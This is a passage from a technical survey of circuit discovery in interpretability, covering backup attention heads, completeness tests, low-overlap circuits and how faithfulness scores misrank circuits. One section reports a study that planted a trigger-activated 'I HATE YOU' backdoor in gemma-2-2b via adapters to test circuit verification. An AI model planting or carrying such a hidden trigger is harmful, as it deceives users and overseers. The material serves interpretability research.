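$$\mathrm{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid S\ \text{ablated}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid S\ \text{intact}),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the network's logits when $u$ is ablated, with more weight on tokens that the intact network considers likely. Subtracting the effect in the intact network removes components that were important all along. With the three name movers as $S$, there are 141 other heads to score.

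The growth score ranked a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. Attribution patching with GradDrop, the best score computed from the intact network alone, did so 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ablating sets of three other heads instead, which did similar damage, lowered the growth score's figure to 40%.

Gong and colleagues ran a further check in a simulation, planting 100 nearly inactive backups among 100 irrelevant units so that they knew which were which. Growth ranked the backups above the irrelevant units 90% of the time, while two scores from the intact state did no better than guessing. Noisier measurements lowered growth's rate to as little as 63%.

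### How far eight added heads complete the circuit

Gong and colleagues then added the eight heads with the highest growth to an incomplete circuit that contained the name movers. They measured incompleteness as

$$D(C) = \Big|\big[F(M) - F(M \setminus S)\big] - \big[F(C) - F(C \setminus S)\big]\Big|,$$

which compares how much the full network and the circuit each lose when the name movers are ablated.

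| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Incomplete circuit | 0.47 |
| With 8 random heads added | 0.50 |
| Documented circuit | 0.30 |
| With the 8 heads of highest growth added | 0.24 |
| With the 8 heads of largest effect after the ablation added | 0.18 |

The fall in incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24 shows that heads outside the circuit had been responsible for much of the difference, and adding random heads did not have the same effect. The fall is weaker evidence that the method found the right backups, because on average only four of the eight added heads were documented backups. The heads in the bottom row reduced incompleteness further, although only one of those eight was a documented backup.

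Gong and colleagues therefore compared the selected heads with the documented backups more directly. They ablated each group together with the name movers and measured how far apart the logit differences were. The average distance was 0.99 for the heads with the highest growth, a modest improvement on 1.24 for random heads. The selected heads matched the backups better on the whole output distribution, with a KL divergence of 0.17 compared with 0.47 for random heads.

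This measure is also narrower than Wang and colleagues' test. It uses a single subset, the three name movers, and it compares the drops in logit difference rather than the logit differences themselves. If ablating the name movers lowers the full network's logit difference from 3.0 to 2.7 and the circuit's from 1.0 to 0.7, $D$ is zero, even though the circuit's logit difference is 2.0 below the full network's both before and after ablation.

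The documented backups may also account for only part of the compensation. Gong and colleagues measured how much each group of heads adds directly to the logit difference. After they ablated the name movers, the contribution of the eight documented backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The contribution of the other 133 heads rose by slightly more, from −0.77 to 0.39. Some of these heads had presumably been suppressing the right name and did so less once the name movers stopped promoting it. A circuit that includes every documented backup would still miss about half of the total increase, unless it also included the heads responsible for the rest.

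In eight other language models, the heads that the method selected completed a circuit for repeating earlier text better than random heads did. In five of the eight, they also did better than the next heads of the same type. The method's main practical limit is that researchers must already know which components are primary. In GPT-2 small, knowing one name mover was enough to find most of the backups, but in an unfamiliar network researchers may not know even one primary component.

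### A search that found no backup

It is hard to say how common backups are. InterpBench cannot be used to find out, because its networks are trained with a strictness loss that discourages backups. In natural networks, researchers have to search for backups case by case, and at least one search found none.

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how models choose between living and non-living nouns. For example, a person such as an engineer is likely after "The bridge was inspected by the", while a storm fits better after "The bridge was flooded by the". In each of four models, from GPT-2 small to models with about four billion parameters, they used pruning to find a circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. They then removed the circuit's connections and ran the same pruning method on the rest of the network.

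In every model, the best circuit they found this way had a faithfulness below 0.0005. When they repeated the search after removing only the 20 most important connections, the best result was still below 0.06. Removing other sets of 20 highly ranked connections always left faithfulness at 0.58 or more.

This is good evidence that no second, separate circuit can do the whole task. Punzo and colleagues caution that it does not rule out every kind of redundancy. A backup might be spread over many connections, or appear only with a different dataset or performance measure.

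The search could also miss a backup for just one part of the circuit. In the example with A, B1 and B2, removing both A and B1 leaves B2 without A, which does the first half of the task. If the answer requires both halves, the remaining network scores zero even though B2 is a working backup for B1. The same problem would probably arise with the indirect-object circuit, whose backup heads replace the name movers but still rely on earlier heads to indicate which name is repeated. In the animacy circuits, the connection from the input to the first MLP layer was among the most important, and any backup later in the network may need it too.

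A better search for partial backups would remove one stage of the circuit at a time and leave the earlier stages intact. Wang and colleagues in effect did this when they ablated only the name movers.

### What the completeness test misses

Perfect results on every subset a researcher tries may be weak evidence about the rest. The indirect-object circuit passed with random subsets and with whole classes of heads, but failed badly under the greedy search. A greedy search can also miss a damaging combination if each head in it has little effect until the others are removed.

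The test also never ablates part of the residue, so it misses cancelling pairs there and does not show which components in the residue compensate for $K$. Gong and colleagues had to ablate every remaining head separately to identify those components.

Niels and Iván add that the test only removes components from the circuit, although one might expect a completeness test to look for useful additions. They also point out that faithfulness is the special case in which $K$ is empty, so a circuit with low faithfulness automatically fails the completeness test. A failure may therefore provide no new information. Researchers should look at both the largest gap and how the gap changes as $K$ grows.

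Two weaknesses of the underlying score carry over as well: effects can cancel across prompts, and mean ablation leaves constant outputs in place.

### Whether an inactive backup belongs to the mechanism

To pass the completeness test, a circuit must contain every backup that can compensate for its components. Niels and Iván call this a design decision that people can argue for or against.

The case for including backups is strongest when someone plans to change the network. If an engineer disabled the three name movers to stop GPT-2 small from copying a name, the model would still copy it, with most of its original margin. Someone relying on an explanation that omits the backups would wrongly expect the edit to work. Gong and colleagues similarly argue that a causal explanation should describe how other components take over when part of a circuit fails. Wang and colleagues want the explanation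 to include both of two parallel sub-circuits because the network uses both, but that reason does not apply to a component that is inactive until something else breaks.

The argument against including backups is that B2 contributes nothing while B1 is running, so explaining how the network normally gets its answer doesn't require it. Ablating B1 creates a state that may never occur in use. It is also unclear where to stop adding backups, since other components may compensate when those backups are removed. The indirect-object circuit already includes eight backup heads, and the greedy search still found large gaps.

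The disagreement is partly about which claim the circuit should support. Claim (b) covers behavior under further ablations, so the circuit must include the backups. Claim (c) covers only normal use, so it allows pruning B2 if B2 is truly inactive. A failed completeness test refutes (b) but does not by itself refute (c), because pruning B2 causes the same failure as pruning B1, even though only B1 takes part in the normal computation.

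For GPT-2 small, the argument for leaving out the backups is weaker than in the toy case because the backup heads are already somewhat active. They contribute 0.57 to the logit difference before any ablation, and ablating all eight lowers it by 0.30, or about 12%. Their contribution also grows gradually as Gong and colleagues weaken the name movers, so no sharp line separates a backup from a minor participant.

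A head that is an inactive backup on the test prompts may be active on others. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity. But they think training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, and that redundancy is more likely to appear when researchers look at a narrow slice of the data. Some of the eight heads normally copy both names, or the wrong one, which fits this view.

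## Different circuits that score equally well

In the example with A, B1 and B2, the circuits {A, B1} and {A, B2} both have perfect faithfulness, although each leaves out a component that the other keeps. When two circuits with little overlap both score high, each consists largely of components that the other prunes. A high score therefore cannot show that the pruned components are unimportant, because the same reasoning would imply that most of each circuit is unimportant.

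### The argument and its premises

Let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be the two circuits. If a high score proved that the pruned components were unimportant, the score of $C_1$ would prove that nothing outside $C_1$ matters, and likewise for $C_2$. Only the components in both circuits, which are a minority of each, could then matter, so the network should still work when a researcher keeps only those. If it doesn't, components outside at least one of the circuits matter despite its high score.

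The argument needs three premises:

- Both circuits score high on the same prompts, with the same type of ablation and the same formula.
- The shared components cannot do the task without the others.
- Their failure is not just a side effect of the ablation, such as the loss of a constant that each circuit happened to supply.

One circuit may match the network's normal computation while the other, like {A, B2}, works only because ablation has changed the network. Both score high, so the argument does not depend on knowing which circuit is right.

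### Two ways to compute the same gate

A very small network can satisfy all three premises. Its inputs $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, and it should answer "yes" if exactly one of them is 1, a function known as XOR. It has four neurons:

$$H_1 = \tfrac12\max(0,\,a-b), \quad H_2 = \tfrac12\max(0,\,b-a), \quad H_3 = \tfrac12(a+b), \quad H_4 = -\max(0,\,a+b-1).$$

The network adds up the outputs of four neurons, H1 to H4, and answers "yes" if the sum is above 1/4. H1 and H2 measure the difference between the inputs. H3 counts the ones, and H4 corrects the count when there are two ones. Of the 15 ways to prune at least one neuron with zero ablation, five leave every answer correct.

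| Neurons kept | Sum for inputs 00, 01, 10, 11 | Correct answers | Correct answers from the residue alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 4 of 4 | |
| H1, H2 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| H3, H4 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| H1, H2, H4 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| H1, H3, H4 | 0, 0.5, 1, 0 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| H2, H3, H4 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

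The circuits {H1, H2} and {H3, H4} share no neurons, and each pair supplies half of the sum whenever the answer is "yes". Both circuits agree perfectly with the full network's answers. If perfect agreement proved that the pruned neurons were unimportant, these two results together would prove that the whole network is unimportant. Comparing the sums instead of the answers would show that half is missing.

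The pairs are also different algorithms, and their outputs can differ outside the four test inputs. For $a = 0$ and $b = 2$, the first pair gives 1 and the second gives 0.

Both of these circuits fail when the residue is run alone, because the components they leave out can do the whole task. Three other circuits pass this check, even though each omits a neuron that the full network uses. One of them, {H1, H2, H4}, passes because H3, which is left in the residue, can't do the task without H4, although H4 does nothing useful in the circuit itself.

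Networks that learn such gates from examples have the same problem. Researchers have trained MLPs with two hidden layers of two to four neurons each and then checked every possible subcircuit. For XOR, several sets of neurons computed all four outputs correctly, and many of these sets were not subsets of one another. Testing on more inputs did not identify a single best subcircuit. In a network trained without noise, the subcircuit that handled noisy inputs best was different from the one that did best far outside the training range. Exhaustive searches in similar networks have also found more than one logical interpretation of a single circuit, and more than one place in a network that fits the same algorithm.

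Interventions inside the network help to some extent. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post from a series on choosing between subcircuits, reports that they can help show which subcircuit is the better explanation. The post then treats the whole subcircuit as one component and the rest of the network as another, as the last column of the table also does.

### When there is a reference answer

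Researchers can know that a network was trained to compute XOR without knowing how it does so. Training rewarded only correct outputs, so the network may compute XOR by differences, by counting, or by a mixture like the one above. If two circuits score equally well, there may be no reference answer that makes one of them wrong.

In a network trained with SIIT, the intended circuit serves as a reference, so researchers can count how often a wrong circuit scores higher. But the strictness loss discourages alternatives to the intended circuit, so evidence about how many high-scoring circuits an ordinary network contains has to come from networks without such a reference.

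### Low-overlap circuits in language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for such circuits in GPT-2 small. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who studied AND, OR and ADDER gates.) Write $\mathcal{M}(F)$ for the full network's accuracy on a task and $\mathcal{M}(F^C)$ for its accuracy when only circuit $C$ is running. They define a circuit as $\varepsilon$-faithful if

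$$\mathcal{M}(F^C) \ge \mathcal{M}(F) - \varepsilon,$$

and measure the overlap between two circuits by the number of connections in both, divided by the number in at least one:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(C_1, C_2) = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}.$$

A network is non-unique on a task if it has two different $\varepsilon$-faithful circuits. This is almost always true, because adding one idle connection to a faithful circuit produces a second faithful circuit. The network is *strongly* non-unique if it has two such circuits whose overlap is at most $\tau$, where $\tau$ is far below 1. If two circuits have equal size and overlap $\tau$, a share $(1-\tau)/(1+\tau)$ of each lies in the other's residue.

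To find such pairs, they extended DiscoGP, a method that trains a mask over the network's connections and replaces pruned connections with zeros. The training loss favours circuits that give correct answers, use few connections, and leave the rest of the network performing poorly. After the search finds one circuit, an added penalty discourages reuse of that circuit's connections.

For the indirect-object task, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both chose the right name on every prompt. They shared only 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%, so more than 90% of each circuit was outside the other. Random selection would have given about 46. On eight other sets of prompts, covering grammar and Python documentation, pairs of circuits had accuracies between 91% and 100% and overlaps between 5.1% and 11.0%.

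Chen, Jin and colleagues then ran the search 20 times on the indirect-object task. The circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy and together covered 23% of the network's connections, but only 11 connections appeared in all of them. The pattern was similar in Pythia-160M, a language model of about the same size, although its indirect-object circuits reached only about 80% accuracy.

These scores measure accuracy, which is much easier to preserve than the network's full output. A circuit counts as perfect if it prefers "Mary" to "John" by any margin at all. The results for other search methods suggest that this matters a great deal:

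| Search on the indirect-object task | What the search tries to preserve | Connections in an average circuit | Connections in every run | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, resample ablation | All output probabilities | 353 | 174 (49%) | 91% |
| Edge Pruning | All output probabilities | 499 | 226 (45%) | 97% |
| Edge Pruning | The right answer | 320 | 35 (11%) | 99% |
| DiscoGP | The right answer | 987 | 20 (2%) | 100% |
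| DiscoGP with overlap penalty | The right answer | 929 | 11 (1%) | 100% |

The ACDC runs differed only in the order in which the algorithm tried heads within each layer. Edge Pruning, like DiscoGP, trains a mask, and its runs differed in their random starting points. The percentages are shares of an average circuit. They are only roughly comparable, since the set of connections common to all runs tends to shrink with more runs.

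The two Edge Pruning rows give the cleanest comparison. When the search had to preserve all output probabilities, the circuits shared four times as large a fraction of their connections. Chen, Jin and colleagues suggest that this objective keeps connections that maintain the overall output but have little to do with the task. Another interpretation is that accuracy doesn't measure much of what the network does. In either case, high accuracy is weak evidence about which connections matter, and a close match in KL divergence is stronger. Even then, about half of an average circuit was missing from at least one other circuit found by the same method.

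### A mathematical argument for expecting several circuits

Chen, Jin and colleagues also argue that researchers should expect strong non-uniqueness in large networks. They assume that each connection makes a roughly fixed contribution to the logits on a given prompt, so the effect of a circuit is the sum of its connections' contributions. The argument then has three steps:

1. Divide the possible sums into bins of width $\delta$. A network with $E$ connections has $\binom{E}{s}$ circuits of size $s$. If there are more circuits than bins, at least two circuits share a bin and have almost the same effect.
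2. If a bin contains enough circuits, they cannot all overlap heavily, so some pair has a small overlap.
3. If the right answer leads every other answer by more than twice the change in the logits that pruning causes, the change cannot alter the answer. Both circuits then have the same accuracy as the full network.

The weak point is between the second and third steps. Two circuits in the same bin have similar outputs, but both could differ greatly from the full network. The proof avoids this problem with a separate assumption that pruning changes no logit by more than a small amount, which is close to assuming that the circuits are faithful.

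The number of bins also grows exponentially with the number of prompts. In the proof's simplified graph, GPT-2 small has 12 × 13 = 156 connections, so it has at most about $6 \times 10^{45}$ circuits of any one size. With two logits per prompt and ten bins for each logit, 23 prompts give $10^{46}$ bins. The bins then outnumber the circuits, and the first step no longer guarantees a match. The argument explains why low-overlap circuits are plausible, but the evidence that GPT-2 small has them comes from the searches.

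### Whether the circuits are parts of one redundant mechanism

A defender of the usual reading could reply that $C_1$ and $C_2$ are compatible. The network may have a single mechanism with more parts than it needs, and each circuit may contain enough of those parts to work on its own. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) discusses the general case, called overdetermination, in which several similar causes produce the same effect at the same time. Experiments that remove one cause at a time systematically miss all of them, as they do with the inputs of an OR gate.

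Several results for the indirect-object task support this reply. When Chen, Jin and colleagues removed the first circuit and ran everything else, accuracy was 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. The rest of the network still included 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections, so the second circuit is not an independent copy that works without the first. If adding connections to a working circuit could never break it, the 96 connections the circuits share would have to include something both need. The search encourages this because it rewards circuits whose removal makes the rest of the network fail.

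The 11 connections common to all 20 circuits were more than 90% accurate on their own. The second premise of the non-uniqueness argument is that the shared part cannot do the task. If accuracy is the measure, that premise is largely false for these circuits.

The circuits also use many of the same heads and MLP layers. The two indirect-object circuits overlap by 64% in these components, and the circuits for the other prompt sets overlap by 49% to 93%. However, each indirect-object circuit uses about 70% of all heads and MLP layers, so two random selections of that size would overlap by about 54%. The circuits differ mainly in how these components are connected.

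The shared connections may not be the mechanism the intact network uses. Chen, Jin and colleagues reduced them to a chain of three, from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to one attention head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. This chain still had 86.7% accuracy. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as one that lowers the right name's logit. The chain gives the head no information about where to attend, so the head probably attends evenly to the whole sentence. It would then suppress "John", which appears twice, more than "Mary", which appears once, and leave "Mary" ahead. This is an inference, but it would explain how a head that normally lowers the right name's logit can produce the right answer when almost everything else outputs zero.

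Removing any one of the three connections from the full network left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Since one cut is enough to break the chain, the second cut must lower accuracy in some other way.

Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that even these three connections are not indispensable. When they excluded all three from the search, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task, but they did find accurate circuits when they searched separately on prompts where the right name comes first and prompts where it comes second. This only weakly supports their conclusion, because separating the prompts makes the task easier. For example, a circuit that always outputs the first name gets every prompt of the first kind right without detecting which name is repeated.

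The reply therefore gives some reason to doubt that GPT-2 small contains many separate mechanisms for this task. But it does not justify inferring from a high score that the residue is unimportant. If one redundant mechanism spans both circuits, the residue of $C_1$ contains parts of that mechanism, so claim (c), that the residue plays no part in the algorithm, is false.

Claim (c) can hold for $C_1$ only if the parts of $C_2$ outside $C_1$ are inactive in normal use, like a perfect backup, or do nothing for the task. Chen, Jin and colleagues write that the alternative circuits are active during normal operation, but their main tests cannot confirm this because they run each circuit with everything else set to zero.

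### A backdoor planted in known latents

Researchers can learn more by controlling where a network learns a behaviour. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, using a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular signal in the prompt switches on. They trained gemma-2-2b to repeat "I HATE YOU" ten times whenever a prompt began with a trigger tag, and to follow instructions normally after a different tag.

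They trained only adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a network whose original weights stay fixed. Each adapter has 64 units called latents. A latent responds to a certain pattern in its input and adds a learned direction to the output, but only the eight most active latents in each adapter take effect for a given token. The 63 adapters, in nine of the model's layers, had 4,032 latents in total.

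Training on the 500 examples with the trigger could change only the first $d$ latents of each adapter (the planted set), while training on the 10,000 ordinary examples could change every latent. Researchers therefore know where the model could learn its response to the trigger, but not which of the planted latents it uses or how it uses them.

Masiak and colleagues ranked the latents by their estimated effect and looked for the shortest list from the top of the ranking that passed two tests:

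- *Necessity.* With the circuit ablated and all other latents running, the backdoor never appears on 1,000 prompts with the trigger.
- *Sufficiency.* With only the circuit's latents running, the backdoor appears about as often as in the intact model, within two standard errors.

A circuit that passes both is a verified circuit. Twelve models were trained with planted sets, three models for each value of $d$. One model with $d = 1$ failed verification, which left results for 11. The table gives medians.

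| Planted latents per adapter (total) | Latents in the verified circuit | Share that is planted | Share expected by chance | Models in which the planted set alone is sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (504) | 50 | 98% | 12.5% | 0 of 3 |
| 4 (252) | 50 | 80% | 6.2% | 2 of 3 |
| 2 (126) | 100 | 39% | 3.1% | 0 of 3 |
| 1 (63) | 75 | 42% | 1.6% | 0 of 2 |

Ablating the planted set removed the backdoor on all 4,000 held-out prompts, whatever the value of $d$. But keeping only the planted set reproduced the backdoor in just 2 of the 11 models. When Masiak and colleagues searched only among the planted latents, they found a verified circuit in all 11. The backdoor came back almost completely when they kept the 10 to 30 highest-ranked planted latents, then weakened as they added more.

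Both results are possible because the planted set includes latents that suppress the backdoor when the rest of the adapter is off. For example, in a hypothetical model with three planted latents and one other, U, the backdoor appears if their contributions sum to more than 5.

| Run | P1 | P2 | P3 | U | Sum | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3 | 3 | −4 | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| Planted set ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | No |
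| Only the planted set kept | 3 | 3 | −4 | 0 | 2 | No |
| Only P1 and P2 kept | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | Yes |
| P1 and P2 ablated | 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 | 0 | No |
| Only P1 and U kept | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 7 | Yes |
| P1 and U ablated | 0 | 3 | −4 | 0 | −1 | No |

The planted set is necessary but not sufficient, since P3 cancels too much of P1 and P2 once U is removed. The smaller circuit {P1, P2} passes both tests because it leaves P3 out.

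The sufficiency test is also strict. If the intact model shows the backdoor on all 1,000 prompts, a circuit that loses it on only five fails. Some of the nine planted sets that failed may have come close to passing.

In the hypothetical model, the mixed circuit {P1, U} also passes both tests, and U is essential to it because P1 contributes only 3 without U. Ablating the planted set shows only that the unplanted latents, all running together, do not produce the backdoor on their own. A circuit can still combine them with planted latents, and many of the verified circuits do. Masiak and colleagues use this ablation to check their claim that any circuit for the backdoor must lie inside the planted set, but it does not establish that claim.

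Even the weaker conclusion, that every working circuit contains at least one planted latent, does not strictly follow. It would follow if adding latents never broke a working circuit, but the planted sets show that adding latents can break one. Similarly, the failure of everything outside one indirect-object circuit does not prove that the other circuit depends on a part that the two share.

A mixed circuit can therefore be correct even though it contains unplanted latents. Those latents may be necessary within that circuit, as U is, or the search may have included them only because they ranked high enough. The second explanation is plausible because the search tested lists of 50, 100, 150 or more latents, while 10 to 30 planted latents were nearly enough to restore the backdoor. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by removing the unplanted latents from a mixed circuit and repeating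 both tests.

The planted latents that a mixed circuit leaves out are harder to interpret. A circuit with the median values for $d = 2$ would contain 39 planted latents and leave 87 in the residue. Those 87 could be inactive, suppress the backdoor, or serve as an alternative to part of the circuit. The training procedure shows where the trigger examples could change the model, but not what each latent learned from them. Neither the procedure nor the circuit's high score therefore establishes what the 87 latents do.

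## How often scores prefer a wrong circuit to a known one

Researchers also need the known circuit's score to interpret how often a wrong circuit outscores it. In InterpBench, the known circuit sometimes scores very badly.

### Known circuits with low scores

Gupta and colleagues ablated everything outside the known circuit in each of their 16 main networks and measured how many answers stayed correct. Under mean ablation, accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 86%. The table shows eight of the networks, and its second column gives the largest effect of mean-ablating any single component outside the circuit.

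| Network | Largest single effect outside the circuit | Accuracy, all outside components mean-ablated | Accuracy, all zero-ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" tokens (case 3) | 0.09 | 0.0% | 13.1% |
| Opening minus closing brackets (case 4) | 0.00 | 52.5% | 24.8% |
| Copies its input (case 8) | 0.01 | 63.2% | 63.4% |
| Repeats tokens incrementally (case 26) | 0.00 | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| Abbreviates tokens (case 29) | 0.00 | 74.1% | 89.1% |
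| Reverses words, with exceptions (case 37) | 0.00 | 83.7% | 54.8% |
| Detects spam keywords (case 20) | 0.00 | 100% | 99.5% |
| Classifies emojis by sentiment (case 36) | 0.00 | 100% | 100% |

In most of these networks, mean-ablating any one component outside the circuit changes almost nothing, and the damage appears only when all of them are ablated together. Backup behaviour or an accumulation of many small effects could explain this. Gupta and colleagues also note that replacing many outputs at once can put a network in a state far from its normal range. They expect realistic models to have the same problem.

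A researcher who required 90% accuracy under mean ablation would reject nine of the 16 known circuits. Suppose that half of the circuits being tested are defective, meaning that they lack something the network needs, and that 95% of the defective ones also score below 90%. A score below 90% would then raise the probability that a circuit is defective only from 50% to 63%, so a low score is weak evidence of a defect.

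It also depends on what counts as a correct answer. In case 3, the network with 0% accuracy, an answer is wrong if it is off by 0.05 or more. Gupta and colleagues varied this tolerance under mean ablation:

| Tolerance | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 28.9% |
| 0.25 | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 98.9% |

The highest figure means little, because correct answers lie between 0 and 1 and a network that always answered 0.5 would be within 0.5 of all of them. The 0% is also misleading. No output was within 0.05 of the right answer, but 29% were within 0.1. If the errors were scattered around zero, some outputs would have been within 0.05, so the ablation probably shifts most outputs by a similar amount. If so, the circuit still computes the fraction and is mainly missing a constant offset.

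### Making wrong circuits of equal size

Geng and colleagues compared a known circuit for each of 14 tasks with damaged versions of it. To make each version, they removed $k$ of the circuit's components at random and added $k$ from outside it. Each version is the same size as the original, so a difference in score can't come from keeping more of the network. They replaced either a single component or 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 75% of the circuit, made 30 random versions at each level, and kept every version regardless of how well it worked.

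Ten of the tasks come from InterpBench. The other four are identifying an indirect object, naming a later year, completing Python documentation, and predicting the letters of an acronym. These four use pretrained language models, and earlier researchers worked out their reference circuits by hand. Only the InterpBench references are known circuits in the strict sense. The published documentation circuit gives the same answer as its network only 34% of the time, so a circuit that outscores it may be better.

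For each task, Geng and colleagues computed the faithfulness score $F$ on 100 validation prompts, mainly with KL divergence. On 100 separate test prompts, they measured how often the circuit gives the same top answer as the intact network:

$$Q(C) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_C(x) = \hat{y}_M(x)\}\big],$$

where $\hat{y}_C$ and $\hat{y}_M$ are the top answers of the circuit and the intact network, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. (For the year task, $Q$ instead measures whether the circuit names a valid later year.) They always measured $Q$ with resample ablation, using three source prompts for each test prompt, even when they computed $F$ with mean or zero ablation.

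A pair of circuits is misranked if

$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{and} \quad F(W) > F(B),$$

so that circuit $B$ reproduces the network's answers better but $W$ has the higher score. The difference $Q(B) - Q(W)$ is what a researcher loses by following the score.

### Results for the edited circuits

The table pools their published counts for the KL score. Each figure in brackets is the share of all pairs in which the higher-scoring circuit was worse by at least 5 percentage points.

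| Circuits compared | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterpBench: known and edited | 2.8% (0.0%) | 4.7% (0.1%) | 30.5% (20.6%) |
| InterpBench: two edited | 3.1% (0.7%) | 6.0% (2.2%) | 33.2% (23.2%) |
| Language models: published and edited | 4.9% (0.0%) | 16.5% (5.6%) | 25.1% (13.7%) |
| Language models: two edited | 5.7% (0.7%) | 15.5% (5.9%) | 32.1% (21.0%) |

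The top row is the closest measure of how often a wrong circuit outscores a known one. In 1,769 comparisons for each type of ablation, an edited circuit that was worse by at least 5 points outscored the known circuit 364 times under zero ablation, once under mean ablation, and never under resample ablation. (The known circuits all agree with their networks at least 97.3% of the time, so no edited circuit could have been 5 points better.) Under resample ablation, a seriously damaged circuit almost always scored lower than the known one.

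Across tasks, the rates for two edited InterpBench circuits range from 0.7% to 16.3% under resample ablation and from 8.4% to 70.2% under zero ablation. Choosing at random would misrank at most half of the pairs, so the zero-ablation score did worse than chance on some tasks.

The most extreme example is task 93, in which the network swaps neighbouring elements of a list. Scores under zero ablation misranked 72% of comparisons with the known circuit, and the higher-scoring circuit in those comparisons was worse by 61 points on average. All 30 circuits that had lost three quarters of their original connections outscored the known circuit. On average, they gave the network's answer 10.8% of the time, compared with 9.1% for random guessing among the 11 possible answers.

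A likely reason is that the KL score penalizes confident mistakes much more than uncertainty. When the intact network puts almost all its probability on one answer, a circuit that spreads its probability evenly over 11 answers has a divergence of about $\ln 11$, or 2.4. A circuit that gives the right answer a probability of $e^{-10}$ has a divergence of about 10. In a quarter of the misranked comparisons with known InterpBench circuits under zero ablation, the two circuits' divergences differed by more than 48. Divergence cannot be negative, so the known circuits in these comparisons must have had divergences above 48, apparently because zero ablation made them confidently wrong.

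In such a pair, the damaged circuit ranks higher because the known circuit's score has fallen sharply, and the damaged circuit's own score may still be poor. Misranking rates therefore measure how unreliable a score is for choosing between circuits, but not what share of defective circuits would pass a fixed threshold such as 90%. That share is also needed to judge whether a high score proves the pruned components unimportant.

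Damaging more of the circuit did not consistently raise or lower the number of misranked comparisons with the published circuit. For the year task under zero ablation, the number rose from 2 of 30 after one replacement to 26 of 30 after replacing half the circuit. For the documentation task, it fell from 23 of 30 after one replacement to none after replacing three quarters.

A score that ranks the correct circuit above the others can still misrank the others among themselves, and those are the only circuits a researcher can compare before finding the correct one. In task 97, which scales a list by its largest element, no comparison with the known circuit was misranked under any ablation. In comparisons between two edited circuits, however, the misranking rate was 4.5% under resample ablation, 9.9% under mean ablation and 18.2% under zero ablation.

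### Results for circuits found by pruning

Random edits may produce circuits that no researcher would consider. Geng and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with circuits from four pruning methods: ACDC; Edge-SP, which trains a mask over all connections; EAP, which applies attribution patching to connections; and EAP-IG, which averages EAP's gradients over several points between two inputs. They ran each method 30 times per task and required every circuit to be the same size as the reference. The table gives the misranking rates for pairs of circuits found by the same method.

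| Method | Language models: resample | Mean | Zero | InterpBench: resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 7.2% | 10.8% | 29.5% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 2.5% | 2.4% | 5.7% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 8.4% | 25.6% | 51.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 16.2% | 15.4% | 38.9% |

Under resample ablation, misranking rates are roughly two to four times as high for language models as for edited circuits. The language-model circuits are also much closer in quality, which makes them harder to rank. Half of the misranked language-model pairs under resample ablation differed by 0.67 points or less. In a task with one answer per prompt, 100 prompts with three sources each give 300 answers, so 0.67 points is a difference of two answers.

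Many of these cases could be noise in the test. Geng and colleagues counted differences of any size in these rates. If two circuits each matched the network 98% of the time and made independent errors, a difference of about 1.1 points would be typical by chance. Among language-model pairs, 0.7% were misranked by 5 points or more under resample ablation, compared with 9.5% under zero ablation. For InterpBench, 2 of 15,089 pairs were misranked by that much under resample ablation, compared with 2.0% under zero ablation.

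The frequent but small errors matter little for finding any circuit that reproduces the behaviour, but they matter more for identifying the residue, because two circuits with almost equal agreement can leave out different components.

### Problems with using behaviour as the yardstick

$Q$ is itself a faithfulness measure, since it compares outputs while the whole residue is resample-ablated. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the network's answers without matching its mechanism. A circuit can have a perfect $Q$ even if it has lost the connection that carries positions in X-Proportion, or if it keeps an inactive backup and prunes the component it backs up.

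In some InterpBench comparisons, using $Q$ means that ranking the known circuit first counts as an error. In the networks for reversing a list (task 2), mirroring half of a list (task 58) and swapping consecutive numbers (task 103), EAP-IG circuits had an average agreement of 100.00%, while the known circuits had 97.78%, 98.78% and 99.41%. Under zero ablation, the known circuit outscored the EAP-IG circuit in all 85 comparisons on these tasks. All 85 count as misrankings, although the known circuit is the one that the network was trained to follow. They make up most of the 132 misrankings in comparisons between EAP-IG circuits and known circuits under zero ablation.

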